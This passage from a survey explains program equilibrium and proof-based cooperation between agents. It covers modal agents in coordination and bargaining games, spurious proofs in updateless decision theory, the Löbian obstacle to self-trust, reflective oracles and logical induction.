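### Left or right: requiring proof for different options

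Two cars meet on a narrow road and can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Ann's agent keeps left if it proves that Bob's keeps left, and otherwise keeps right. Bob's agent keeps right if it proves that Ann's keeps right, and otherwise keeps left. Each rule works well with a copy of itself, since two agents like Ann's would both keep left and two like Bob's would both keep right.

Let a be "Ann's agent keeps left" and b be "Bob's agent keeps left". Then a ↔ □b and b ↔ ¬□¬a.

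| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent | left | right | right | right | right |
| Bob's agent | right | left | left | left | left |

At world 0, each agent has the "proof" it is looking for, so Ann's agent keeps left and Bob's keeps right. At world 1, Ann's agent has no proof that Bob's keeps left, because Bob's kept right at world 0. Bob's agent likewise has no proof that Ann's keeps right, because Ann's kept left at world 0. Both agents take their default actions from then on, and the cars collide.

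The searches fail for a reason that applies to all agents of this type. An agent takes its default action because some statement has no proof. PA cannot prove that the agent will take that action, because PA cannot prove that any statement is unprovable. Ann's agent searches for a proof that Bob's takes its default, and Bob's searches for a proof that Ann's does, but neither proof exists. In the stag hunt and Hi-Lo cases, each agent searched for a proof that its partner would take the non-default action, and Löb's theorem shows that this proof exists.

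Ann can prevent the collision by giving her agent a stronger system. If it searches in PA+1, it ignores world 0.

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent, searching in PA+1 | left | left | left | left | left |
| Bob's agent, searching in PA | right | left | left | left | left |

If only Ann's agent searches in PA+1, it finds a proof that Bob's agent takes its default, so both keep left. If only Bob's agent searches in PA+1, both keep right, which is Ann's default. The agent with the stronger system adapts to its partner, much as Howard's slower program had to take account of a faster simulator. If both search in PA+1, they collide again. Critch, Dennis and Russell later proved a version of the original mismatch for agents with a limit on proof length.

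### Choosing an agent is a coordination game

These results make it possible to write down the game between the agents' programmers. In the Hi-Lo game, suppose each programmer chooses between an agent that requires a proof to play High and one that requires a proof to play Low.

| | Proof needed for High | Proof needed for Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof needed for High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Proof needed for Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

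This is the Hi-Lo table again. Replacing actions with proof-searching agents has left Ann and Bob with exactly the problem they started with.

In the stag hunt, the corresponding table is different from the original.

| | Proof needed for stag | Proof needed for hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof needed for stag** | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **Proof needed for hare** | 0, 3 | 3, 3 |

When the rules differ, both agents take their defaults. The one that requires a proof to hunt stag catches a hare, and its partner hunts stag alone and gets nothing. So whichever agent Bob chooses, Ann does at least as well by requiring a proof for stag as by not requiring one, and strictly better if Bob requires one too. Proof search removes the risk from the stag hunt, which usually seems harder than the Hi-Lo game. Hi-Lo had little risk to begin with, and in that game Ann and Bob still need a reason to expect the same option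 from each other.

### Players who prefer different matches

In the Battle of the Sexes, suppose Ann prefers a film and Bob prefers a concert. Each player gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's, and 0 if they don't meet. A player insists by going to their own favourite and yields by going to the other's.

Suppose each agent insists unless it proves that its partner insists. At world 0 both yield, because everything is provable there. From world 1 on, neither can prove that the other insists, so both insist. Ann's agent goes to the film, Bob's goes to the concert, and they get nothing. The opposite rule, to yield unless the partner provably yields, also fails, because both agents yield and Ann's goes to the concert while Bob's goes to the film.

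In both pairs, the agents follow the same rule if it is described in terms of insisting and yielding, but different rules if it is described in terms of places. When both insist by default, Ann's agent requires a proof to go to the concert and Bob's requires one to go to the film, so they fail in the same way as the two drivers. If both instead require a proof to go to the concert, both go there. In that case, Ann's agent yields only if it finds a proof that Bob's insists, and Bob's insists only if it finds a proof that Ann's yields. Bob gets his favourite, even though Ann's agent insists by default.

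In all these cases, two agents match only if they require proof for the same option, which is then the option they both choose. When left and right are symmetric in a game, proofs in PA cannot settle which to choose, because swapping the two words throughout a proof that both agents keep left gives an equally valid proof that another pair keeps right. The agents' programmers therefore need a convention, a focal point or some feature of the payoffs to choose between the two pairs.

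### Games in which the players must differ

A shared rule doesn't help when a phone call is cut off and one person has to call back while the other waits. If Ann and Bob submit the same deterministic program, and it receives only the partner's text, both copies have the same input and make the same choice. For example, if the program calls back unless it proves that its partner calls back, both copies call. If the program is a modal agent, writing it in two different languages doesn't help either, because modal agents with the same formula make the same choice against each other.

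One remedy is to tell the programs who made the original call. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* includes similar information in its definition of a modal agent for an arbitrary game. Such an agent knows which player's position it occupies and has one formula for each action, exactly one of which holds. The players can also submit different agents. The post illustrates this with a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 10 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 2, but they would average 5 each if exactly one defected and each was equally likely to be the defector.

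If Ann and Bob randomise separately in the ordinary version of this game, they can average at most about 3.29 each, by cooperating with probability 4/7. They can do better by having modal agents play for them. Ann picks one of two agents at random, and Bob does the same with two others. The post defines the four agents so that in every pairing one defects and the other cooperates, and each player has an even chance of getting the 10. Neither player needs to know which agent the other will pick, because the agents respond to each other.

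This plan isn't an equilibrium, since Bob could submit DefectBot and exploit both of Ann's agents. The post fixes this with an endless series of agents, each of which also checks how its opponent behaves against earlier members of the other series. It also proves that any equilibrium where either player averages more than 2 requires such complexity, in the form of agents of unlimited rank.

Matching pennies has no equilibrium when the players can randomise only over which modal agent to use, because each agent is itself deterministic. Whatever distribution over modal agents Ann chooses, Bob has an agent that wins almost every time, and the same is true with the players swapped. The post restores an equilibrium by allowing the agents themselves to randomise.

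### Searching from the best outcome to the worst

In a game like Hi-Lo, where the players rank the matching outcomes the same way, the payoffs suggest which option to look for first. Slepnev's program looked for proofs in a fixed order and acted on the first one it found. The corresponding agent for Hi-Lo has three steps.

1. Look for a proof that the partner plays High. If there is one, play High.
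2. Otherwise, look for a proof that the partner plays Low. If there is one, play Low.
3. If there is neither proof, play High.

When two of these agents play each other, both play High. The search in step 1 succeeds at world 0, so both play High there, and it succeeds at every later world for the same reason. The result would be the same even if step 3 were "play Low".

The agent is nearly the same as the one that played High unless it proved that its partner played Low, but adding the search in step 1 raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2. The search matters because PA cannot rule out that there are proofs both that the partner plays High and that the partner plays Low, even though this never happens if PA is consistent. The search determines what the agent does in that case. The agent also plays Low against a program that always plays Low, and High against the agent that requires a proof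 to play Low.

Agents that search for proofs in a fixed order may still fail to meet if their orders differ. Suppose Ann's agent looks first for a proof that Bob's goes to the film, and Bob's looks first for a proof that Ann's goes to the concert. At world 0, Ann's agent goes to the film and Bob's goes to the concert. At world 1, each finds where the other went at world 0, the only earlier world, and follows it there, so Ann's goes to the concert and Bob's goes to the film. From world 2 on, no search succeeds and both take the default in step 3, so they meet if and only if their defaults are the same place.

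The proof of a theorem in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* contains the closest published construction. It starts from any equilibrium in which each player submits one particular agent, where agents can randomise. If some outcome is better for everyone, each player replaces their agent with one that does its part in that outcome if it finds a proof that all the others do theirs. By Löb's theorem, all the new agents do their parts. If one player submits an agent that departs from this plan, the other agents return to the old equilibrium, so that player gains nothing.

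In the Hi-Lo game, this construction leads from Low-Low to High-High. In the film-or-concert game, it can start from the equilibrium in which both players randomise and each get an average payoff of 2/3. Meeting at either place would be better for both, so the proof works with either as the target. The proof shows that a good equilibrium exists, but Ann and Bob still have to choose the same one.

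### Cooperative oracles

Modal agents behave in only one way against each other because everything they take into account about their partner is inside a box (the provability operator). *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an approach that allows several consistent outcomes and then selects a good one. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult it, randomising its answers where necessary. Many different sets of answers usually fit the definition of such an oracle, and each correctly describes how the machines behave when the oracle gives those answers.

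For example, suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with exactly the probability that the other cooperates. Both could then cooperate with any shared probability from 0 to 1, and the oracle's answers would be correct. A cooperative oracle selects the case where both always cooperate. In the Hi-Lo game, two machines that copy each other's probability of playing High would likewise both play High.

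The selection uses Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. This standard is too weak if it takes account of every machine, because each machine has a counterpart with opposite preferences, so any change that helps one machine hurts another. A later instalment of *Cooperative Oracles* illustrates the problem by adding a third player to the Prisoner's Dilemma, who has no actions but prefers whatever is worse for the other two. Every outcome is then Pareto optimal, including mutual defection.

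Garrabrant's solution is to consider only the players whose behaviour a computation depends on. The two prisoners consult the oracle about each other but not about the bystander, so the bystander's preferences don't affect the outcome the oracle selects for them. The rule can't make the oracle give false answers or override a player's program, so a player who always defects will still defect. *Distributed Cooperation* adds that a procedure exists for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the kind a cooperative oracle would produce, and extends the procedure from two players with two options each to any finite number of players and options.

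A cooperative oracle resembles the authoritative book in Sugden's argument, but its recommendation must never be Low-Low when High-High is also consistent. The players match because they consult the same oracle. In the choice between the film and the concert, though, both matches are Pareto optimal, and the one the players reach depends on which cooperative oracle they have.

Garrabrant's series was also meant to cover bargaining, by letting each player specify what they would consider a fair outcome. It builds on Yudkowsky's idea for dealing with people who have different notions of fairness. Suppose Ann proposes how to divide $100, and both get nothing if Bob refuses. Bob thinks $50 each is fair, but Ann asks for $60. If Bob always refuses, two people with slightly different ideas of fairness never reach an agreement. If he always accepts, Ann has a reason to ask for more. He can instead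 accept with a probability just below 5/6, so that Ann averages slightly less than $50 and gains nothing by asking for $60. They still reach an agreement most of the time. The players don't need to share a standard of fairness, but each still needs one of their own, and Garrabrant considered the problem of defining such a standard wide open.

### Bargaining between programs

Conitzer and Oesterheld consider the choice between equilibria an important and neglected problem that affects every method they discuss for getting AI systems to cooperate. Researchers have mostly tried to find any equilibrium rather than a good one, partly because finding the best is harder and partly because many standard test games are two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibrium strategies are equally good. In games with room for cooperation, each player may choose its strategy from a different equilibrium that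 is slightly better for itself, and the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example with programs that read each other's code. Two AI assistants have to agree on a time for their employers, here called Ann and Bob, to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob, slot 2 is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Bob, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Ann and Bob both get nothing if their assistants choose different slots.

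Ann thinks Bob will probably submit a program that demands slot 2 but gives way to "always slot 1". She therefore submits "always slot 1", her best choice, and expects a payoff of 3. Bob expects the same of Ann, with the slots reversed, and submits "always slot 2". The programs read each other correctly, but Ann and Bob don't meet. Each made the best choice given what they expected, but their expectations were wrong.

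Programs that search for proofs are vulnerable to the same tactic. Suppose Ann submits a program that always goes to the film. If Bob's agent insists by default, it finds a proof that Ann's program insists, and yields. If his agent yields by default, it finds no proof that Ann's program yields, so it yields too. Ann gets her favourite outcome in both cases, but if Bob also submits a program that always insists, they both get nothing. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues more generally that a conflict that leaves everyone worse off can still be worth risking beforehand, if the agents are uncertain about each other and have sufficiently extreme preferences or expectations. It still predicts that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict.

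DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the players' original demands unchanged. Each player puts their program inside a renegotiation program.

1. Check whether the partner's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the original program against it.
2. If it is, work out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. Look up which outcome each player would accept in place of that result. The replacement must be at least as good for both.
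4. If the two players have named the same replacement, carry it out. Otherwise, keep the original result.

In the example, both players could name slot 3 as the replacement for every mismatch. Each would then get 1 instead of 0 after a mismatch, and a player whose original demand succeeds would still get 3. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that never makes any player worse off and sometimes makes someone better off.

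A player might still worry that being willing to compromise weakens their original demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by assuming, roughly, that each player is certain the partner's program won't respond more harshly to a program merely because it can renegotiate. Each player then expects to do at least as well with a renegotiation program as without one. Under similar assumptions, each is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where they get the lowest payoff that any efficient outcome would give them.

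The efficient outcomes in the scheduling game give each player a payoff of either 3 or 1, so each is guaranteed at least 1. In the Hi-Lo game, where High-High is the only efficient outcome, the guaranteed minimum would be 2. The guarantee is therefore strongest where the players agree about what is best. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the minimum can't be raised in games where the players' interests partly conflict, because players may hold expectations under which they get no more than that, even if they renegotiate repeatedly. The method also requires each program to recognise that the other has the right structure, which two programmers working separately might not achieve.

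Larger groups also have the problem of alliances. Barasz and colleagues found it easier to imagine two agents agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to divide a prize they lose unless a majority agrees. *Modal combat* has a version with three pirates and ten gold coins. Each pirate proposes a division, and if no two proposals match, the treasure goes overboard. Whatever the three do, some pair could gain by taking the third pirate's share and splitting it. Submitting modal agents doesn't change this, because the pair could submit different agents together.

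### An implicit invitation

Andrew Critch, who studied agents with a limit on proof length, has suggested that people sometimes cooperate through reasoning like Löb's. If each member of a group would help once they expected everyone to help, that expectation can be self-fulfilling. *Löb's Theorem for implicit reasoning in natural language* illustrates this reasoning with a party host's message: "If you're implicitly invited to the party, then you're invited." You are "implicitly" invited if your invitation follows from what you know.

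You can work out from the host's message that you are invited, even though it doesn't seem to invite you. The reasoning follows the proof of Löb's theorem, with "implicit" in place of "provable". It starts from the sentence "If this sentence is implicit, then you're invited." If that sentence is implicit, you can work out that you are implicitly invited, and by the host's message you are then invited. The sentence is therefore true. Since you derived it from things you know, it is also implicit, so you are invited.

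The host has chosen which conclusion is self-fulfilling, just as the author of an agent chooses which option needs a proof. If the message had been "If you're implicitly not invited, then you're not invited", the same steps would show that you are not invited. Sending both messages would imply a contradiction, although each looks harmless on its own. The agent with an ordered search avoids this problem by acting on a proof of Low only if it has no proof of High.

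Critch stresses that Löb's theorem is not about people. Human thinking isn't perfectly rational in any precise sense, so a guest could accept every premise and still not feel invited.

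## 2010–2025: whether a perfect logical agent can reason about itself

Agents like FairBot look for one particular proof and act on the result. They never compare their options, although game theorists expect a rational player to do so. To compare options, a player has to work out what would happen if it took each one, including those it will not take. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models treat the agent as separate from its environment and give it a known rule linking each action to a result. A program whose opponent can read its code is instead part of the situation it reasons about, so what it proves about that situation may include facts about its own choice.

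### Spurious proofs

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies an agent that compares its options using proofs, following a model of Slepnev's. In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent asks what would follow if its own algorithm gave a particular output. For each action, Benson-Tilsen's agent tries the possible payoffs u in a fixed order and keeps the first for which PA proves that if it takes the action, its payoff is u. It then takes the action with the highest payoff found. The agent has an oracle for provability, so every search ends.

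Suppose this agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. PA proves that if it takes the $10 note, its payoff is 10, but the agent may still take the $5 note. This happens if it tries a payoff of 5 first for the $5 note and 0 first for the $10 note. Let φ be the sentence "the agent takes the $5 note".

1. PA proves that if the agent takes the $5 note, its payoff is 5. The agent finds this proof and values the note at 5.
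2. Suppose φ is provable. The agent can't take both notes, so it is also provable that the agent does not take the $10 note.
3. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So "if the agent takes the $10 note, its payoff is 0" is provable.
4. The agent tries a payoff of 0 first for the $10 note, so it finds this proof and values the note at 0.
5. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5 note.
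6. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem it proves φ, and the agent takes the $5 note.

PA has not proved anything false. The agent doesn't take the $10 note, so any statement that begins "if the agent takes the $10 note" is true in the logician's sense. But someone choosing between two notes wants to know what they would get by taking the other one. The proof that leads the agent to leave the $10 note exists only because the agent leaves it. Benson-Tilsen calls a statement like the one in step 3 a spurious counterfactual.

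The outcome depends on the search order. If the agent tried 10 first for the $10 note, it would find the ordinary proof and take the note. Step 4 also requires PA to prove which of the two proofs the agent would find first. If the argument worked for every search order, the same steps would also prove that the agent takes the $10 note, and PA would be inconsistent.

Checking proofs does not protect an agent from this problem. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from another program and acts on it if it is valid. Action 1 gives the agent 5, and any other action gives it 10. The other program looks for a proof of the sentence "If the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5." If there is a proof, the program passes it on and the agent takes action 1, so the second half of the sentence never applies. The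 sentence is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

If the world has to complete a long calculation before it returns 10, the ordinary proof that 10 is available becomes longer, while the spurious proof stays about the same length because it doesn't depend on that calculation. The other program may therefore find the spurious proof by accident, without being malicious, if it looks first at the actions likely to have short proofs.

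### Two such agents in the Hi-Lo game

Two agents that compare their options in this way can both end up playing Low. Suppose Ann's agent and Bob's agent each try 0 as the first possible payoff for High and 1 as the first for Low. Let φ be "both agents play Low", and suppose φ is provable. Then it is provable that Bob's agent plays Low, and so that if Ann's agent plays Low, she gets 1. It is also provable that Ann's agent does not play High, and so that if it does, she gets 0. Her agent finds both proofs and plays Low, and Bob's does the same. PA therefore proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem both agents play Low.

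If each agent instead tries a payoff of 2 for High first, the same argument with "both agents play High" in place of φ shows that both play High. The search order determines which equilibrium the agents reach, as it did for the agents that looked for proofs about their partner in a fixed order.

When the two agents are copies, the proof that High pays 0 is as misleading as the proof about the $10 note, because a copy of an agent that played High would play High too. The proof is less clearly misleading when the agents have different programs, because if Bob's agent would play Low whatever Ann's did, High would bring Ann nothing.

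### Acting against any proof of one's own choice

Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy, which Slepnev built into the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent follows three steps.

1. For each action, check whether PA proves that the agent does not take it. If so, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that PA proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

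Researchers call the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proved that the agent leaves the $10 note, the agent would take it and the theorem would be false. Assuming PA proves only truths, it therefore has no such proof. This means PA also can't prove that taking the note pays 0, because combining that with the ordinary proof that taking it pays 10 would prove that the agent leaves it. The agent therefore values the note at 10 and takes it.

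A limit on proof length could replace the oracle, but the agent's behaviour would then depend on an arbitrary number.

With this remedy, two copies of an agent both play High in the Hi-Lo game. PA proves that they choose alike, so High yields 2 and Low yields 1. The remedy can fail, however, if the agents check their options in different orders in the first step. The chain of worlds, in which every statement counts as provable at world 0, shows this failure if an agent whose options have equal payoffs takes the one it checks first.

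| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents that both check High first | High | Low | High | High | High |
| Ann's agent, checking High first | High | Low | High | High | High |
| Bob's agent, checking Low first | Low | High | Low | Low | Low |

At world 0, each agent takes the first option it checks. At world 1, it takes the other option, because the first step makes it take an option it has avoided at every earlier world. Two agents that both check High first therefore match on High at world 0 and on Low at world 1. From world 2 on, they have proofs that High pays 2 and Low pays 1, so they play High. But when Ann's agent checks High first and Bob's checks Low first, they mismatch at worlds 0 and 1. At world 2, each agent has a proof that both of its options pay 0, so it takes the one it checks first, and they mismatch again. Both players get 0 because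 their agents check the options in different orders, although the order makes no difference to an agent choosing alone.

Benson-Tilsen has other reservations. An agent that plays chicken seems to undermine its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose the $10 note is worth 10 unless PA proves that the agent leaves it, and then it is worth 0. PA has no such proof, so taking the note would actually pay 10. But the agent takes it only in worlds where "the agent leaves the note" counts as provable, and in those worlds it pays 0. PA therefore proves that taking it pays 0, and the agent takes the $5 note.

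Yet Benson-Tilsen proves that nothing much milder is enough for agents that know their own search order. To guarantee the best action whatever the payoffs are, such an agent must start every search with the highest possible payoff or a value above all of them. This works like playing chicken, because if PA proved that the agent avoids an action, the agent would find a proof that the action yields that first value.

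### Trusting an equally strong reasoner

An agent needs more than perfect reasoning about its own choice to rely on another agent's reasoning. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, two of the researchers behind FairBot, described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a paper on agents that build other agents.

Suppose Ann's agent builds a helper to achieve some goal. Both reason in PA, and the helper acts only after proving that its action will achieve the goal. Before switching the helper on, Ann's agent wants to prove that whatever the helper does will work, without knowing which action it will choose. Ann's agent can prove that the helper will have a proof, but it also has to get from "there is a proof that this action achieves the goal" to "this action achieves the goal" for every action the helper might choose. This step has the form □φ → φ, which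 by Löb's theorem PA proves only when it already proves φ. Ann's agent can therefore take the step only for actions that it could have proved effective by itself.

Ann's agent could approve the helper if it reasoned in a stronger system, such as PA with an extra axiom for every sentence φ, stating that φ is true if PA proves it. But it could not then approve a helper that used the same extra axioms. An agent using this method can trust only reasoners weaker than itself, which excludes its copies and its future self.

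The obstacle applies only to proofs the agent has not seen. If Bob's agent sends Ann's a complete proof in PA that both will play High, Ann's agent can check it and accept the conclusion. If Bob's agent only reports that it has found such a proof, Ann's agent cannot in general conclude that both will play High, even if it can prove that the report is accurate.

Two FairBots still cooperate, because neither has to believe what the other proves. Each cooperates when it finds its proof, whether or not the conclusion is true. Trusting PA would require □φ → φ for every sentence φ, but the FairBots need this implication only for "both FairBots cooperate", and their programs guarantee that case. A FairBot can therefore cooperate even with another whose proof system contains a false axiom, although no agent should trust everything that system proves.

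*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle is only apparent. No agent can show from first principles that its own reasoning is reliable, just as David Hume found no purely logical justification for learning from experience. The truth of a proved statement also depends on what its symbols refer to, which the formal system does not settle. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling will reach false conclusions about some positions, however carefully it reasons. So every agent has to assume, outside its formal system, that what it proves is true, and revise that assumption when experience contradicts it. It can then assume the same about other agents' proofs in the same system.

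In an exchange about the essay, a critic asked what the agent does with this assumption. If the assumption affects its decisions, the agent is reasoning in a stronger system, made up of the original system and the claim that the original is reliable. It can then trust partners who use the original system, but not partners who make the same assumption it does. Extending the assumption to cover the stronger system itself would make that system inconsistent. If the assumption has no effect on its decisions, the agent still cannot approve the helper.

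The essay's author answered that a helper's further assumptions don't matter as long as it acts only on proofs in the original system. The author also thought that any definition of trust under which an agent fails to trust itself must be wrong. The critic thought that restricting the helper to those proofs in effect made it weaker again. The critic later withdrew the demand for a definition of trust that guarantees the obstacle, but still did not understand how the proposed agent would work.

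Both sides accepted Löb's theorem, and the essay does not describe an agent that can prove its own copy reliable. The essay's proposal is more convincing as advice to designers. A designer who is confident in PA can program an agent to act on any valid PA proof, whoever supplies it, and the agent does not have to prove that this is wise. People who call FairBot unexploitable rely on PA in the same way, since FairBot cannot prove that PA is consistent.

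### Reflective oracles

A halting oracle can determine whether any ordinary program stops, but an agent with one still cannot in general predict an equally powerful partner, because the partner may consult the oracle too. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) therefore defines an oracle that answers questions about machines with access to that same oracle.

These machines can toss coins as well as consult the oracle. A question consists of a machine M and a number p from 0 to 1, where M is certain to stop with output 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every such question:

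- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, at random and with any probabilities.

The last rule prevents a contradiction when a machine asks the oracle what it will do and then does the opposite. Suppose a machine M asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. If the oracle always answered 1, M would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would also be wrong, because M would then always output 1. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, M outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

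Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that can answer all such questions at once. Any list of probabilities for the oracle's answers determines how the machines behave, and the machines' behaviour determines which answers would be correct. A reflective oracle is a list that is correct for the behaviour it produces, which mathematicians call a fixed point. The machine that does the opposite shows that there may be no fixed point if every answer has to be certain. If the oracle can randomise, it can give either answer with any probability from 0 to 1 when M's probability equals p. This is enough to apply a generalisation of the fixed-point theorem that John Nash used to show that every finite game has an equilibrium.

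An agent uses the oracle to choose between two actions as follows. First scale the payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1, which in the Hi-Lo game means dividing them by 2. Then define a machine E that runs the game once with Ann's choice set to High and once with it set to Low, and outputs 1 with probability

(payoff from High − payoff from Low + 1) / 2.

On average this is above 1/2 exactly when High is the better choice. Ann's agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and plays High if the answer is 1 and Low if it is 0. Running the game includes running Bob's agent, but his agent only asks the oracle one question and never simulates Ann's, so the simulations don't nest forever.

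If Bob's agent plays High with probability q, Ann's average payoff on the new scale is q from High and (1 − q)/2 from Low. E then outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + 3q/4, which is above 1/2 when q is above 1/3. The oracle's answers are correct if it answers 1 to both agents' questions, which makes both play High, or 0 to both, which makes both play Low. They are also correct if it answers 1 to each with probability 1/3. These three cases are the Nash equilibria of the Hi-Lo game.

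Fallenstein and colleagues prove this for games in general. The agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their questions are reflective, and for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. In matching pennies, the agents cannot both predict each other's choices with certainty without contradiction, so the oracle's answers must lead each agent to choose heads half the time. In the Hi-Lo game, the agents predict each other's probabilities perfectly and choose the best reply, but whether they play High depends on which reflective oracle they have.

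These agents don't need to play chicken. E sets Ann's choice to each option in turn, so the comparison never relies on a statement about an option that is true only because she won't take it. But E also holds Bob's choice fixed, even if his agent is a copy of hers. Two copies therefore defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

### Learning to predict a partner

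So far, each player has known the partner's program, but players who meet repeatedly could also learn how their partner behaves. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game who respond optimally to their beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if those beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player initially gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually follows.

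The condition is harder to meet than it seems. Suppose Ann and Bob play the Hi-Lo game repeatedly, and each thinks the other either always plays High or always plays Low. Ann thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob always plays Low, and Bob thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Ann always plays High. In the first round Ann plays Low and Bob plays High. Ann is now certain that Bob always plays High, so she switches to High. Bob is certain that Ann always plays Low, so he switches to Low. Each then sees the other switch, which they had considered impossible because they had not allowed for a partner who responds to their moves.

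A solution needs a large class of strategies that contains best replies to beliefs about the class itself. The computable strategies are not enough, because a best reply to beliefs that cover all of them need not be computable. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein found a suitable class in 2016, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. The class consists of the strategies that machines with a shared reflective oracle can follow. It includes every computable strategy, and a player can use the oracle to work out a best reply to beliefs about the whole class.

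Players who don't know the rules of the game may never try the actions that would correct their mistakes, so Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had them use Thompson sampling. From time to time, each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. These players also come close to a Nash equilibrium.

Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), constructing a class that meets Kalai and Lehrer's requirements. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can make a series of guesses at each answer that eventually stop changing, though it may be impossible to tell when they have. This makes the theory at least distantly plausible for real machines. Wyeth and coauthors find it hard to justify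 the assumption that all players use the same oracle. That assumption matters a great deal in the Hi-Lo game, because Ann could have an oracle that leads its users to High while Bob has one that leads its users to Low.

Successful learning does not guarantee High either. If Ann and Bob both start out 80 per cent confident that the other always plays Low, both play Low in the first round, become certain that they were right, and play Low for ever. Their beliefs contained a grain of truth, and they have learned to predict each other perfectly.

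### Logical induction

Real reasoners don't know all the logical consequences of what they know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) drops the assumption that they do and sets a standard for an agent that is still working out the consequences. A logical inductor is a program that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal system such as PA and revises these probabilities day by day. Each probability can be read as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The standard requires that no trader whose strategy is reasonably quick to compute can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

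Suppose a simple rule generates a new provable sentence every day, and the inductor keeps pricing these sentences at 60 cents. A trader who noticed the pattern could buy a ticket each day and profit without limit as the proofs came in. The inductor therefore has to learn the pattern and move its prices for new sentences towards $1, often long before it proves them.

Sentences about the inductor itself don't lead to a contradiction. If the inductor prices a new sentence each day, stating that the sentence's own price that day is below 50 cents, the prices approach 50 cents. An inductor also learns to trust its later prices. Roughly, its present probability for a sentence, given that it will later price the sentence at 90 cents or more, is at least about 90 per cent. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the inductor isn't proving that its later beliefs are true. Demski's *Understanding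 Trust* examines the related question of which agent designs "tile", meaning that an agent with the design would build successors that also fit it.

Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty with options the agent will not take. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent that gives an action probability 0 can't calculate its expected payoff given that it takes the action, because that would mean dividing by 0. One could make the agent immediately take any action it gives probability 0, as in playing chicken, but in at least one framework this may only raise that probability to an infinitely small one.

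### Which perfect agents are possible

Whether a perfect logical agent is a consistent idea depends on what it has to be perfect at.

| What the agent can do | Consistent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find every proof in PA | Yes, with an oracle | Some statements about its partner may remain unsettled |
| Prove that everything it proves is true | No, if its system contains PA | Löb's theorem would let it prove a contradiction |
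| Predict with certainty every agent as powerful as itself | No | Such an agent can use the prediction and do the opposite |
| Know the exact probabilities of such agents' choices | Yes, if they share a reflective oracle | Random answers remove the contradiction |
| Have a place for every assumption it could describe about a partner | No | Brandenburger and Keisler's paradox |
| Improve its probabilities for logical statements without end | Yes, and a program can do it | It never has to know every consequence at any one time |

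The idea of an agent that finds every proof is therefore consistent, provided that the agent doesn't also have to certify its own system or predict everyone with certainty. But a consistent agent can still choose badly, like the one that leaves the $10 note, and none of the consistent abilities in the table rules out playing Low. Depending on the type of agent, the choice between High and Low can come from its search order, the oracle it shares with its partner, or its starting beliefs. Two agents that differ in these respects may fail to match.

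## 2016–2026: agents with a limit on proof length

An agent with an oracle can learn that no proof exists, but a real program has to stop looking at some point. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot that looks only for proofs of at most k symbols. It has finitely many candidate proofs to check, so it always stops and needs no oracle.

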